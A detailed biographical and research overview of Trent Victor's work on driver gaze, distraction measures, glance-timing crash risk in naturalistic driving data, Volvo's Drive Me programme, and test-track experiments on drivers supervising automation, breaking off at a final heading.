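# Trent Victor: from driver-vision research at Uppsala to safety research at Waymo

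## Eye tracking at Volvo and the Uppsala doctorate

Trent Victor studies why drivers crash. He trained in psychology and computer science, joined Volvo in 1996, and now works at Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company. His main posts:

- From 1996: Volvo Technology, the research company of the Volvo Group. According to a biography at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, he was at different times group manager for cognitive ergonomics, product area manager for driver and work environment, and senior specialist in safety analysis and human factors.
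- 2005: doctorate at Uppsala University.
- By March 2013: technology specialist at Volvo's truck business, and a competence area leader at SAFER, the vehicle and traffic safety centre at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. He gave his installation lecture as adjunct professor at Chalmers on 18 March, according to SAFER's *Trent Victor now adjunct professor* (2013).
- By 2015: senior technical leader for crash avoidance at Volvo Cars, where he was responsible for safety in the self-driving programme Drive Me, according to the biography with his talk *The Role of Attention in Increasingly Autonomous Driving* (2015).
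- Now: director of safety research and best practices at Waymo. The profile Swiss Re's *Trent Victor* also lists an earlier adjunct professorship at the University of Iowa.

Two separate companies jointly own the Volvo trademark, and Victor has worked for both. The Volvo Group makes trucks. It owned Volvo Cars until 1999, when Ford bought the car business. According to Volvo Cars, the Chinese company Geely has owned it since 2010. Victor's early papers came from the Volvo Group after the sale to Ford, although he planned his experiments for both a truck and a passenger car.

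### Inattention, and why it was hard to measure

Inattention is a mismatch between where a driver's attention is and where safe driving needs it to be at that moment. Distraction is inattention in which something other than driving, such as a phone or a passenger, draws the attention away. Researchers disagreed for years about what counted as distraction. Kircher (2007), in *Driver distraction*, a literature review for the Swedish road research institute VTI, found that some counted a driver lost in thought as distracted, while others required an outside object or event. Participants at a 2005 conference in Toronto spent much of their time trying to agree on a definition.

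It is easier to measure where drivers look than what they are thinking. A glance is one continuous look at a single area, such as the road ahead or a display. "Eyes off path" is the time during which the driver is not looking in the vehicle's direction of travel. A driver can have her eyes off path and still be attentive, as when she checks the mirror before changing lanes.

In *On the Need for Driver Attention Support Systems*, Victor (2000) argued from crash statistics that cars should help drivers stay attentive. Inattention was the most common primary cause of collisions, accounting for an estimated 25–56%. Distraction and "looked but did not see" were more common than falling asleep. Focus group participants worried about new gadgets such as mobile phones and navigation systems, but Victor noted that older causes, such as loose objects and other passengers, remained large. He proposed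 giving drivers continuous feedback on their own behaviour, as well as a warning when they crossed a threshold.

Either kind of help requires measuring the driver's eyes while the car is moving, which was difficult in 2000. The first commercial eye trackers appeared only in the 1970s. Before then, according to the survey *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), experimenters restricted what drivers could see. They used an aperture device that cut off peripheral vision, a helmet with a translucent shield that could drop over the eyes, and even wooden planks in front of the windscreen. Early mobile trackers were unwieldy and intrusive, and Sodhi, Reimer and Llamazares still used head-mounted equipment in *Glance analysis of driver eye movements to evaluate distraction* (2002).

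Head-mounted equipment is poorly suited to naturalistic driving studies, in which cameras and sensors record ordinary people driving their own or loaned cars for months with no experimenter present. Researchers usually filmed the driver's face instead and had staff code the video by hand, which works for research but is far too slow to trigger a warning.

### The Volvo/ANU platform

Volvo and the robotics laboratory of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra developed a tracker that did not touch the driver. In *A Technical Platform for Driver Inattention Research*, an undated paper that cites work from 2000, Victor described a measuring system built around this tracker for a Volvo S80 car or a Volvo FH12 heavy truck.

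Two cameras point at the driver's face. Software stores small image templates of points on the face and finds the same points in each new pair of pictures. Because the cameras view the face from slightly different positions, the software can calculate the distance to each point from the offset between the two pictures. It uses the points together to work out where the head is and which way it faces, and uses the eyes to work out the direction of gaze. It also registers eye closure.

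Gaze data don't show what the car did while the driver looked down, so Victor added a commercial lane tracker, which measured the car's position in its lane and how often it crossed the line. A logger read the CAN bus, the network over which a vehicle's components exchange data, and collected speed, pedal use, gear, steering angle, indicators and use of the displays. An experimenter used sixteen switches to mark tasks and events as they happened. One program logged all of these streams together, and researchers could later check the automatic data against time-coded video of the face, the lane and the cabin.

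The purpose of combining so much was to give a support system context. Victor wanted it to detect when two things happened together, such as the vehicle ahead braking suddenly while the driver's eyes were off the road. This is a narrower and more useful target than looking away alone, and the Australian partners later worked on it. In *Driver Inattention Detection based on Eye Gaze–Road Event Correlation*, Fletcher and Zelinsky treated driver and vehicle as one system and matched gaze against what was happening on the road.

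Victor had only preliminary road tests of the tracker to report. He put tracking reliability above 95%, and the tracker worked at night, over bumps and in the flicker of sunlight through trees. Ordinary glasses caused no trouble, but with sunglasses it could follow only the head. It could distinguish a glance at the speedometer from one at the tachometer beside it, but Victor gave no figure for angular error and left the full account of accuracy for later. The experiments with the complete platform were also still to come, so there were no findings yet about inattention.

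### The thesis of 2005

According to the platform paper, Victor was at the Graduate School for Human-Machine Interaction in Linköping. He earned his doctorate at Uppsala with the thesis *Keeping Eye and Mind on the Road*. Its main claim is that drivers depend on *proactive* gaze, which means they look at the centre of the road ahead to guide what they are about to do.

*On-to-off-path gaze shift cancellations lead to gaze concentration* (Nilsson, Victor and colleagues, 2020) summarises research on how far ahead of their actions people look. In everyday tasks the eyes run about one second ahead of the action they guide. On a quiet rural road a driver looks mostly at a point that the car will reach in one to two seconds. A look at a display interrupts this visual information, and the driver has to rely on prediction until the eyes return to the road. In his thesis, Victor used several distinctions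 to explain inattention. He separated using vision to guide action from using it to identify things. He also distinguished attention that follows the current action from attention that a sudden stimulus captures or that the driver directs towards a goal.

Study I dealt with the method. A tracker produces a stream of gaze angles, which must be sorted into fixations, when the eye rests on something, and saccades, the quick jumps in between. The standards of the time relied on people doing this from video. Victor developed an automatic analysis for the purpose-built tracker and validated it. This is probably the work in Victor, Blomberg and Zelinsky (2012), *Automating Driver Visual Behavior Measurement*, which the three had written in 2001. The same analysis produced several new measures of gaze concentration, the narrowing of a driver's gaze towards the road centre.

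In Study II Victor compared visual tasks, which require the driver to look at something inside the vehicle, with cognitive tasks, which occupy only the mind. During visual tasks drivers spent much less time looking at the road centre, and when they looked back at the road their gaze was much more tightly clustered than usual. During cognitive tasks their gaze also tightened, but they spent more time looking at the road centre because the tasks gave them no reason to look inside the vehicle.

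Study III tested whether the eye-movement measures change when a task or a road gets harder. It matches the journal paper by Victor, Harbluk and Engström (2005), *Sensitivity of eye-movement measures to in-vehicle task difficulty*. The data came from 119 people and four routes within HASTE, a European Union project on in-vehicle systems and traffic safety. One route was a motorway in real traffic, one was a simulated motorway, and the other two were rural roads in two different simulators. The drivers used artificial navigation systems whose difficulty the experimenters could set.

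As the visual task got harder, drivers looked less at the road centre and more often at the display, for longer and more varied lengths of time. Their gaze became more concentrated on the road when they did an auditory task or when the road was more demanding, such as a curved rural stretch compared with a straight one. Two of the newer measures, percent road centre and the standard deviation of gaze, were more sensitive, more reliable, and easier to calculate than the established counts of glances.

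### Percent road centre

Percent road centre is the share of a driver's gaze that falls on the central area of the road ahead. The thesis definition, quoted by Kircher, is the percentage of gaze data points belonging to fixations, over a fixed period such as a minute, that fall within a circle 16 degrees across. The circle is centred on the driver's own most frequent gaze angle during normal driving. Fifty metres ahead, it is about 14 metres wide, so it includes the lane, the neighbouring lanes and the roadside, but leaves out the dashboard and most things to the side. Victor's platform paper had already cited older studies, from before cars had modern displays, in which 90–95% of fixations lay within 8 degrees of the centre.

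The standard deviation of gaze complements it by measuring how much the gaze angle away from straight ahead, √(horizontal² + vertical²), varies across data points. A low value means a narrow gaze.

The following minutes of driving are invented, and they count seconds instead of data points to keep the sums simple.

| Invented 60-second window | Seconds on road centre | Percent road centre |
|---|---|---|
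| Ordinary driving, with looks at mirrors and speedometer | 48 | 80% |
| The same, plus ten looks of 1.5 seconds at a display | 33 | 55% |
| The same, plus a single 5-second look at a phone | 43 | 72% |
| An absorbing hands-free call, with hardly any mirror checks | 57 | 95% |

The display task lowers the percentage because the driver spends time looking at the screen instead of the road. The call raises it because the driver looks less at the mirrors and the surroundings. If the percentage were used as a score of attentiveness, the absorbed caller would rank first. A high value therefore cannot prove attention. The driver may be thinking about something else, or may be sensibly concentrating on a difficult bend. The row with the phone shows another weakness. Five seconds without a look at the road is a long time at speed, but it lowers the percentage for a full minute by only eight points.

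### Warnings, and trouble with the thresholds

Victor's design for a distraction warning took account of both problems. *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, by Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, describes how his algorithm combined percent road centre with the length of single glances. It used a somewhat larger circle, with a radius of 10 degrees. The algorithm warned the driver of visual distraction if the percentage over one minute fell below 58%, and treated a percentage above 92% as a sign of cognitive distraction. The average in ordinary driving on real roads had been about 70–80%.

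Kircher and colleagues then examined the measure outside the laboratory. Seven people each drove a Saab with a remote eye tracker for about a month, covering 4,350 kilometres on average. A competing algorithm, AttenD, decided when to warn them. AttenD gives the driver a two-second buffer that drains while the eyes are away from the traffic scene and refills when they return. The seat vibrated when the buffer reached zero. For about the first ten days, the system recorded its warnings without issuing them.

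The two methods agreed fairly well. Percent road centre was around 70% when AttenD rated the drivers fully attentive, had dropped to about 40% ten seconds before a warning, and reached its lowest point roughly when the buffer ran out. But drivers' eyes did not return to the road noticeably faster with the seat-vibration warnings on than with them off. With seven drivers, the researchers ran no statistical tests, and because AttenD triggered the warnings, the study did not test Victor's thresholds. Kircher and colleagues also pointed out that there is no accepted ground truth for distraction, so two measures can agree and both be wrong.

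In a companion paper on the same drives, *Considerations When Calculating Percent Road Centre from Eye Movement Data*, Ahlstrom, Kircher and Kircher checked whether gaze data must be sorted into fixations and saccades. The curves with and without sorting had a correlation of 0.95, so a warning system could skip that step. But percent road centre averaged 36% for fixations and 44% for all gaze data, so a threshold chosen for one version would be wrong for the other.

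Those averages are also far below 70–80%. None of the seven drivers averaged 58% by either calculation. Victor's larger circle would have raised their figures, so the comparison is rough, but a limit of 58%, used unchanged in an everyday car, would probably warn people much of the time. For one driver, almost a tenth of the gaze counted as "road centre" was on the rear-view mirror. Ahlstrom and colleagues attributed this to drift in the tracker's calibration, not to the measure itself.

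Kircher and colleagues mention a simulator study by Annie Rydström with values above 90% in baseline driving, with no extra task. That leaves almost no room below the upper threshold of 92%. *Measuring drivers' gaze concentration* (Djerf and Ryckenberg, 2023), a Chalmers master's thesis that compares such measures across two kinds of eye tracker, lists intoxication as another condition, besides distraction, that narrows the gaze.

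### What a concentrated gaze leaves out

Fifteen years after the thesis, Victor helped find out how the narrowing happens. Nilsson and colleagues put 36 men aged 35 to 50 in a moving simulator and gave them a memory task. The men heard a digit every two seconds and pressed a button when it matched the one one or two places earlier. Meanwhile, they drove past an exit hidden behind a hedge and through a crossroads with a car approaching from the right.

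During the memory task, the men moved their eyes from the road ahead to the side less often. The task did not affect movements from the side back to the road. The researchers also checked whether drivers were merely postponing glances until a free moment, and found that the missing glances typically never came. Such a narrow sample is weak evidence about women or older drivers. Nilsson and colleagues also cite a contrary result, a 2019 study by Desmet and Diependaele in which a hands-free conversation on a quiet motorway widened the spread of gaze.

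Whether gaze concentration is dangerous depends on the road. On a motorway, most of what matters is straight ahead, so a narrower gaze might help. Nilsson and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for the lower risk of rear-end collisions during phone conversations found in Victor's later naturalistic research. At a crossroads, a driver who doesn't glance right has a higher percent road centre than one who does, and is more likely to miss a car coming from that side.

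## Crash research for Volvo trucks, SAFER and Chalmers

Simulators and test routes can show how a task changes a driver's gaze, but they rarely show which changes lead to crashes. After his doctorate, Victor increasingly used recordings of real crashes, first from an American study of 100 cars and then from one with more than 3,000 drivers.

### Posts at SAFER, Chalmers and Iowa

SAFER, the centre behind much of this work, brings together Swedish vehicle makers, universities and public authorities to research traffic safety. Chalmers hosts it and is its legal entity. SAFER had 25 partners at the time of *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Victor, Dozza and colleagues, 2014), the large crash study Victor led there. Chalmers' undated web page *Safer* gives the number as close to 50.

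At Volvo's truck business, Victor specialized in human-machine interaction, which covers the displays and controls a driver uses. SAFER says he was deeply involved in many of its naturalistic driving projects as a competence area leader. He was also one of two scientific leaders of the International Conference on Driver Distraction and Inattention.

His adjunct professorship at Chalmers was in the Department of Applied IT and formed part of a Volvo partnership programme with universities, according to SAFER's *Installation seminar* (2013). In his installation lecture he named five research priorities:

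- where drivers really look before a crash
- efficient tests and criteria for good displays and controls
- eye and head tracking in real time
- new ways of interacting with a vehicle, such as voice control and head-up displays
- human factors in assisted and automated driving

A biography at Digital Futures, a research centre in Stockholm, lists his adjunct professorship at Iowa among his posts before Waymo but gives no dates.

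### Glance timing in the 100-car data

The 100-car study was an early naturalistic driving study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Researchers had already used it to show that drivers spent more time looking away before crashes and near crashes than in ordinary driving. They had added up the time spent looking away within six seconds, so the total didn't show when each glance happened.

In *Timing Matters*, Victor and Dozza (2011) separated a driver's last glance from the earlier ones. They used 437 crashes and near crashes and 4,785 clips of ordinary driving. Each crash clip ran from five seconds before the "precipitating event" to one second after it. This event starts the dangerous sequence and is typically the vehicle ahead beginning to brake. In their example, a driver looks away four times, for 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 seconds. The last glance accounts for 0.8 of the 3.7 seconds in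 total, and the earlier "glance history" for 2.9.

They expressed risk as odds ratios, which compare how common something is in crashes with how common it is in ordinary driving. Suppose drivers are texting in 20 of 100 crash clips and in 5 of 100 ordinary clips (invented numbers). The odds are 20 to 80 and 5 to 95, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.8. Because crashes are rare, the risk of a crash is roughly 4.8 times as high when drivers text. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the activity is less common in crashes. A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, chance could explain the result.

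| Time looking away | Odds ratio, glance in progress at the precipitating event | Odds ratio, glance history |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 seconds | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5–1.0 seconds | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.0–1.5 seconds | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.5–2.0 seconds | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Over 2.0 seconds | 3.6 | 2.2 |

A glance of just over a second was clearly risky if the vehicle ahead began to brake during it. Earlier glances mattered only when they added up to more than two seconds, and Victor and Dozza suspected that even this effect came from single long glances. They advised drivers to keep glances under a second and time them well. But the sample was small, the clips of ordinary driving were not matched to the crashes by driver or road, and the data did not show clearly what the other vehicle was doing. Their next project addressed all three problems.

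### The "Safer Glances" study

The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) ran the largest naturalistic driving study up to that time. More than 3,000 volunteers aged 16 to 98 drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors in six American states, most of them for one to two years. The cameras filmed the road and the driver's face and hands. The full archive contains data from about 50 million miles of driving and more than a million hours of video.

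Victor's project, known as "Safer Glances", was one of the first to analyse these recordings. He managed it from February 2012 to July 2014, according to SAFER, and both Volvo companies were partners. In March 2013 he still worked for the truck business, but by the time the team reported its results, his main employer was Volvo Cars, which lent him to Chalmers for the study. His seven co-authors came from Chalmers, Volvo's truck business and the universities of Wisconsin and Michigan, according to Victor and colleagues.

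The team studied only rear-end conflicts, in which a driver hits or nearly hits the vehicle ahead. The final sample had 46 crashes and 211 near crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits. For each of these 257 events, the team added one matched baseline, a clip of the same driver at a similar speed and in similar traffic, weather and light. Victor and colleagues report that nearly four-fifths of these clips came from the same trip as the event. Comparing each driver with herself keeps generally careless drivers from distorting the result. The team also used unmatched, random baselines.

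Victor and colleagues examined more than 50 distracting activities, most of which were too rare to give a clear answer. These are the main results for crashes and near crashes together:

| Activity | Odds ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Texting | 5.6 | 2.2–14.5 |
| All visual-manual use of portable electronics (looking at a device and handling it) | 2.7 | 1.4–5.2 |
| Talking or listening on a mobile phone | 0.1 | 0.01–0.7 |

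### Three measures of a driver's glances

The name of an activity gives only a rough idea of its danger. A driver can tune a radio with brief looks on an empty road or with long ones in a queue. The team therefore looked for the glance measures that best separated crashes and near crashes from ordinary driving, and arrived at a combination of three:

- **Eyes off path just before the crash.** This is the share of time the driver was looking away between three seconds and one second before impact. For near crashes the team counted back from the lowest time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or course.
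- **Mean glance length.** This is the average duration of the off-path glances in the last 12 seconds.
- **Mean uncertainty.** The team calculated a value that climbs towards 1 while the driver looks away and sinks towards 0 while she watches the road, and averaged it over the same 12 seconds. Several glances with only brief looks at the road in between push it up.

The first measure is the reverse of percent road centre: the share of time a driver looks away from the road, calculated over two seconds instead of a minute. A driver who looked away throughout those two seconds had an odds ratio of 5.9 compared with one who watched the road. Victor and colleagues also tested whether looking away earlier added to the risk, and found no substantial effect once they accounted for these two seconds.

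All three measures together did only modestly better than the first alone, scoring 317.1 against 320.4. The score rewards fit and penalises extra variables; lower is better, and a gap under 2 hardly matters. The team chose the settings of the uncertainty formula by judgement rather than fitting them to the data, so better settings might widen the gap. The published text describes the second measure as the mean glance length, but the results table labels it as the longest glance.

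The team tested whether glances could explain why some activities were riskier than others. Glances accounted for the risk of handling portable electronics in general, but not for all of the extra risk of texting or the low risk of phone conversation. The test was weaker than the team had planned. Because of a misunderstanding, the people coding the video recorded activities only for the six seconds around the precipitating event, so the team had to use a simpler glance measure from those six seconds instead of its best model.

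### How a short glance leads to a crash

Risk can't be measured from glances alone, because it also depends on what the vehicle ahead does. A two-second look at a phone does no harm if that vehicle keeps its speed. The team therefore compared the timing of each driver's last glance with the movement of the vehicle ahead.

For this it used inverse time to collision, which is 1 divided by the time to collision. The inverse is zero when the gap is not closing, because the vehicles would never touch. It rises as the gap shrinks or closes faster. Its rate of change shows how quickly a harmless situation is becoming dangerous.

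The SHRP 2 drivers generally looked away at sensible moments, when the vehicle ahead was not getting visibly larger, as drivers had tended to do in an earlier car-following study for NHTSA. Those who crashed had typically looked away just before the gap began to close, and did not look back until they could no longer avoid the collision. The glance need not involve a phone. *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* opens with a driver who looks over her shoulder for a gap in the next lane just as the car in front brakes.

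The following numbers are invented. In each case, inverse time to collision is zero when the driver looks away and then rises at a steady rate. Its value when she looks back is that rate multiplied by the length of the glance, and 1 divided by that value gives the time left before a collision.

| Glance | Rate of change (per second squared) | Inverse time to collision afterwards (per second) | Time to collision afterwards |
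|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.3 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 seconds |

The short glance at the fast rate leaves the driver less time than the long glance at the slow rate. She has to react and brake within that time, and she has even less if the vehicle ahead is still slowing down.

Most of the crashes in the sample involved a glance shorter than two seconds. Drivers make far more short glances than long ones, so more of the short ones happen to coincide with sudden braking. The higher crash count therefore does not show that short glances are more dangerous.

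In a second group of crashes, drivers looked away when the gap was already closing, often because something made the vehicle ahead hard to see. Four of the 46 drivers who crashed had watched the road for the full 12 seconds before impact. The team did not investigate such cases systematically, but suggested false expectations, short following distances and poor braking or steering as possible causes.

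### What the team recommended

American guidelines for in-vehicle displays limit glances to two seconds. Victor and colleagues concluded that a display could meet this limit and still contribute to crashes, so designers should reduce short glances as well. They also recommended longer following distances, because drivers who looked away almost never crashed if they had started more than two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control can keep such a distance, and automatic emergency braking can help when the driver looks back too late.

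Collision warnings could also take the driver's attention into account. Victor and Johan Engström, his co-author on the 2005 eye-movement paper, had reviewed such real-time countermeasures in a 2008 book chapter. A very distracted driver might need a warning even when the threat is still small, while an attentive driver may not need one even when it is large. Adjusting warnings this way would reduce false alarms, which are common because a system that measures only distance and speed cannot easily distinguish a driver who is braking late on purpose from one who has been taken by surprise.

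The team found that glances before crashes went more often to portable devices than to equipment built into the car. This finding and the support for active safety systems were both convenient for vehicle makers, which employed Victor and two of his co-authors. But the results are plausible, and a technical committee of the American programme reviewed the work before publication.

### The puzzle of phone conversations

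An odds ratio of 0.1 seems to mean that talking on the phone cuts the risk of a rear-end conflict by 90%. Earlier naturalistic studies of commercial drivers, mainly long-haul truckers, had also found a lower risk. Critics objected that the comparison clips were poorly matched and that the effect might apply only to near crashes. Victor's team found the effect among car drivers, using closely matched clips, and recorded no crashes during phone conversations.

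However, only four near crashes and roughly 13 of the matched baseline clips (about 5%) involved phone conversations, so the confidence interval is wide, from a 30% to a 99% reduction. The comparison group was everyone not in a phone conversation, including people who were texting, so the result does not show that a call is safer than simply driving.

Victor and colleagues considered several explanations:

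- **Calls keep tired drivers awake.** This may hold for long-haul truckers, but few of the drivers in this sample were drowsy.
- **Calls narrow the gaze towards the road ahead.** Victor and Dozza had found this in the 100-car data. In the new data, drivers looked away just over 20% of the time whether or not they were on the phone. There was some sign of narrowing if the team left out looks at the phone when hanging up.
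- **Calls replace riskier activities.** A driver who is talking is less likely to be texting.
- **Calls change where drivers look.** While talking, they looked away mostly to the mirrors and the left and right parts of the windscreen, and hardly at all at other distractions. Such glances follow the traffic more closely, and they are near enough to the road ahead for the driver to notice a looming vehicle from the corner of her eye.

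The team thought the last explanation fitted best but called for more detailed analysis. Another American study of real driving, *The Impact of Hand-Held and Hands-Free Cell Phone Use on Driving Performance*, supports the distinction between talking on a phone and handling it. Drivers took their eyes off the road less while talking on a hand-held phone and more while dialling or operating one. They often handled the phone during hands-free calls too.

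These findings don't show that calls are safe at a crossroads. Braking for a vehicle that suddenly looms ahead is largely automatic, but noticing a red light or planning a turn takes more thought. In the simulator study by Nilsson and colleagues, a memory task made drivers look to the side less often, which points to the same danger.

### Limits of the data, and later work

Rear-end conflicts make up only about 29% of crashes. The crashes in the sample were also fairly minor, some too slight to meet the criteria for a police report. Victor and colleagues expected the rare combination of a long glance and a fast-closing gap to be more common among serious crashes, so the finding about short glances may not hold for deaths and severe injuries.

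Near crashes pose another problem because analysts found almost all of them by searching for hard braking, but found most of the crashes through automatic crash notifications and reports from the study sites. Searching for hard braking selects drivers who reacted, whereas 17% of those who crashed did not react. Victor and colleagues warned that this could make near crashes differ from crashes in unmeasured ways. The combined odds ratios mostly describe the near crashes, since there were 211 of them and only 46 crashes.

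The archive was 20–30% complete when the team requested data from it in the summer of 2013. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* covers the finished collection, in which analysts identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near crashes from about 5.5 million trips. These include events other than rear-end conflicts, so researchers could use them to test whether the same mechanism applies there too.

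Victor and several of his co-authors also developed a way to estimate what would have happened if a driver had looked away for a longer or shorter time. In *How does glance behavior influence crash and injury risk?*, Bärgman, Lisovskaja and colleagues (2015) took 37 of the crashes and 186 of the near crashes and kept the vehicles' movements up to the point where the driver reacted. They replaced the driver's glances with a typical range of glance lengths. The simulated driver began braking hard 0.4 seconds after looking back at the road. For each event, the simulation gave the probability of a crash and of a serious injury.

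The calculation gives long glances extra weight, because a critical moment is more likely to fall within a long glance than a short one. If a driver makes equal numbers of one-second and three-second glances, she spends three-quarters of her time looking away in the longer ones. Bärgman and colleagues used the method to compare ordinary driving with tuning a radio, and with two variants of the radio task, one without glances of two seconds or more and one with every glance 10% longer. A manufacturer could test a new display in the same way before anyone crashed while using it. But the method assumes that the critical moment comes at random, whereas drivers try to look away when the road ahead seems calm.

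## Volvo Cars and drivers who supervise automation

Victor left Volvo's truck business for Volvo Cars sometime between March 2013 and mid-2014. By June 2015 he was senior technical leader for crash avoidance. According to Autocar Professional's *Volvo Cars' safety experts recognised for excellence by NHTSA* (2015), he worked on eye monitoring to reduce distraction from infotainment systems, on crash avoidance systems and on self-driving functions. He was also responsible for safety in Drive Me, Volvo's self-driving programme.

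On 8 June 2015, at a vehicle safety conference in Gothenburg, NHTSA gave awards to Victor and to Jonas Ekmark, a Volvo Cars colleague who had helped develop automatic braking. The agency gives these awards every two years to four or five people from around the world. Autocar Professional reported that Victor had by then filed more than 20 patents and published over 60 papers.

### What became of Drive Me

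Volvo announced Drive Me in 2013 and promised 100 self-driving cars on Gothenburg's roads in 2017, with members of the public in the driver's seat. The cars were to drive themselves on selected roads without oncoming traffic, cyclists or pedestrians. In the announcement, which Dezeen quoted, Volvo said that nobody could expect the driver to be ready to intervene suddenly in a critical situation. Volvo was therefore promising an automated driving system, which does all of the driving under set conditions without human supervision. In 2016 it planned to expand the project to London, with 100 fully autonomous cars in 2018 (Korosec, 2016, *Volvo's Self-Driving Car Project is Heading to London*).

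Volvo cut the programme back in December 2017, the month the first two families received their cars. It planned to involve up to 100 people over four years, instead of 100 cars, and to start them on driver assistance that was already on sale, according to ETSC's *Volvo dials down the hype on automated driving trial* (2018). Volvo acknowledged that its technology wasn't ready and expected its first car that could drive without supervision by 2021, Autoblog (2017) reported. The families had to watch the road and step in when necessary, although Volvo had originally said it would not rely on drivers to do this.

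### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

Supervised automation, which the car industry calls Level 2, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver must watch and step in when needed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". One that applies directly to drivers is that the better the system works, the less closely people watch it and the less able they are to take over. A 2013 meta-analysis of 18 studies, from fields such as aviation and process control, found that more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures.

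Drivers can't learn a system's limits from ordinary use, because serious crashes are rare. In Sweden, passenger cars travel about 39 million kilometres for every crash with a severe or fatal injury. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would take 2,600 years to cover that distance. Even if a system had such crashes a hundred times as often, its owner would still go 26 years between them on average.

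### The test-track experiments

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reminders and training could keep drivers ready to act while they supervised automation. The 106 participants were Volvo Cars employees who did not work on driving automation. Each spent about half an hour in a Volvo XC90 on the AstaZero test track near Gothenburg, following a robot-controlled XC90 at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic.

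Test software kept the car in its lane and at a constant distance from the car ahead. A safety driver sat in the back, and a test leader watched the participant's face on video and triggered the reminders by hand. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" experiment because people behind the scenes do work that the participants attribute to the machine.

After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a balloon representing a stationary car or a filled garbage bag. Participants could see the object briefly as they came over a crest, more than ten seconds before reaching it, but the lead car then hid it until the swerve, when they had about three seconds left. The 2018 paper gives the remaining distance as about 20 metres, but a car at 70 km/h covers 58 metres in three seconds. The follow-up paper *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor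 and colleagues, 2021) gives a more plausible 60 metres.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short: supervise the car | None | Balloon car | Car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered away |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the driver's role and the car's limits | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 5 crashed |
| 3, first half | 30 | Classroom training with videos | Eyes on the road | Balloon car or bag | 7 crashed |
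| 3, second half | 30 | The same training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | Balloon car or bag | 9 crashed |

In the first experiment, drivers became extremely inattentive. All 30 looked away for more than two seconds at some point, and 11 looked away for more than eight. The longest glance, at the centre of the steering wheel, lasted almost 40 seconds. One driver slept through the conflict. The instructions may have encouraged this inattention, since they described the car as designed to drive itself for the whole route and told people to keep their hands off the wheel.

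The reminders in the second experiment used an algorithm similar to the one in Victor's 2005 thesis. A message appeared if the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at once, or for most of a 12-second period. With these reminders, no driver looked away for longer than eight seconds. The median share of drivers' off-road glances that lasted more than two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%.

Halfway through this drive, the car also drifted slowly into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. The drift should have warned the drivers that the system could fail, but 5 of the 16 still hit the garbage bag fifteen minutes later.

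The third experiment added explicit training. Drivers learned that the system did not detect objects on the road and watched a video about an obstacle they would have to avoid themselves. Half of them also received a reminder whenever they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds. Even so, 16 of the 60 drivers crashed.

Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an object that was in plain view. Victor and colleagues attribute this to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver falsely believes that the automation will handle a threat she can see. Afterwards, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. The average was 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among the others. One driver had almost steered, but expected the car to go around the bag. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they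 had realised too late that they needed to act.

Where drivers looked still mattered, however. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. The drivers who crashed were looking at the object at the end, but some had had less time to work out what the car was going to do.

The team concluded that designers can either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car is only assisting and the driver must stay actively in charge. The experiments support the team's diagnosis of the problem better than they support the second option. Manuals, training and reminders all failed to make the driver's role clear enough, and the team tested no design that succeeded.

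The study almost certainly won the Jerome H. Ely award, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society gives for the outstanding paper in each volume of its journal *Human Factors*. The society's *Award Recipients* page doesn't include paper titles, but its 2019 entry for the 2018 volume lists Victor and the same five co-authors.

### Hands on the wheel, and trust

Linda Pipkorn, a researcher at Chalmers, led a closer analysis of the same 76 drivers. She analysed the data and wrote the first draft, and Victor supervised and helped design the study. The team used the video and vehicle data to time when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked.

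Requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers respond sooner. Those with the requirement typically began steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and those without it 1.6 seconds before, a difference that chance could explain. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Drivers who crashed and drivers who did not differed much more clearly in trust. Pipkorn and colleagues counted 46 drivers with high trust, 26 with low trust and 4 in between, and all 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. Low-trust drivers typically started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for high-trust drivers. But participants rated their trust after the event, so someone who had just crashed may have reported high trust to explain why. More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the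 object, so trust alone did not determine who crashed.

The result on hands is weak because the groups were small. In the third experiment, 9 of 30 drivers crashed when required to keep their hands on the wheel, and 7 of 30 crashed without the requirement. The true effect on the crash rate could be anything from a reduction of about 16 percentage points to an increase of about 29. The requirement might also help with other failures, such as a sudden steering error, or keep drivers from picking up a phone. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers responded faster to unannounced failures with their hands on the wheel than off it.

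### Would this happen on a real road?

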